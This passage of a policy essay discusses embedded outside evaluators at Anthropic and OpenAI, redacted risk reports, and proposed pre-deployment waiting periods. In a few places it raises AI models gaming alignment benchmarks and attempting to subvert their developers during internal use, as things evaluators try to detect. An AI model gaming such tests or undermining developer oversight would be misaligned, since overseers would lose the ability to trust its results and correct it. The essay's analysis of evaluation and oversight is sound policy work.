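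The access revealed something that a test of the model alone would have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close to two the company thought the figure was.

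In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, by which time the best time horizon would have roughly doubled on METR's own trend. Embedded evaluators who report only at the end can therefore still be too late to inform a decision. Warning the company privately during the work would be faster, but the public couldn't see whether anyone acted on the warning.

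### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that this kind of access leads to useful results. The Anthropic assessment illustrates the problem. METR had eleven weeks of unusually deep access, but outsiders received mainly a conclusion. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

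Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science is too immature to support much of the current talk of auditing. In Cotra's view, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. It is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. Most of the companies' safety claims are also too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

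Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort on verifying claims and more on producing evidence, and to publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate about standards, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. METR's later report on Anthropic fell well short of this goal, though not by METR's choice.

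Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. Apollo also warns that this arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The disagreement with Cotra is partly about how specific the claims can be. One claim in Apollo's new project at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute this claim, but finding none would confirm it only if the search was good enough, and the methods are still immature.

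Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI signed similar agreements with METR and two other organisations in November. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

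More than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on how to keep embedded evaluators' work credible. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on what they find. They also ask each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Having several would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly one, but they could all make the same mistake if they examine the same evidence with the same immature methods.

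### Waiting periods and their critics

A fixed waiting period doesn't require anyone to agree on how dangerous a model is, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes one as part of an outline for American legislation. He also wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

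Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal that would require developers to wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, but a government agency could make it much longer. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and the government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment.

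Critics mostly object that the wait is too short to slow AI development much. Lifland estimated the slowdown using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people.

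| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These are medians or single results from a very uncertain model, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimated effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models, so a developer might avoid the wait by advancing in small steps. Somebody would have to measure each model to decide whether the rule applied.

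Amodei had argued earlier that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer extremely inadequate. Häggström supposes that AI might need only six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days at most. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, but supports the waiting period as a first step.

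A wait that does little to slow the field could still give evaluators time to work. Fourteen days would cover METR's usual ten business days of access but leave almost no time to act on the results. In 60 days, an evaluator could spend five weeks timing a person on a 200-hour task and still have more than three weeks to test the agent. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, so it would have needed the longer version of the wait.

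But the 60-day wait restricts what the developer does with the model in research. It doesn't stop the developer from selling the model on the first day, and by itself it doesn't require anyone to spend the 60 days testing. It therefore offers little protection against cyberattacks by customers.

### No minimum testing time

American companies have also made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, the Accord advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as a way to meet its own commitments.

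Amodei's proposed wait sets no minimum testing time before release, and neither does a commitment to take in outside evaluators. A company could keep that commitment and still release a model that its evaluators had never tested. The American government has a framework for judging which frontier models companies may release, but Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what it contains. The group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records about the framework, but they revealed very little, so the public can't tell whether it sets a minimum testing time.

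Outside evaluators have had anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days. A legal minimum would help those who get none, but any fixed number of days would soon be out of date, because the tasks needed to test the best models keep getting longer. A rule could instead specify the work that has to be finished. For example, it could forbid a general release until every attempt at the longest tasks has ended and reviewers have read the suspicious runs. The required time would then grow with the length of the tasks. Someone other than the developer would have to choose those tasks, since a developer in a hurry could choose short ones.
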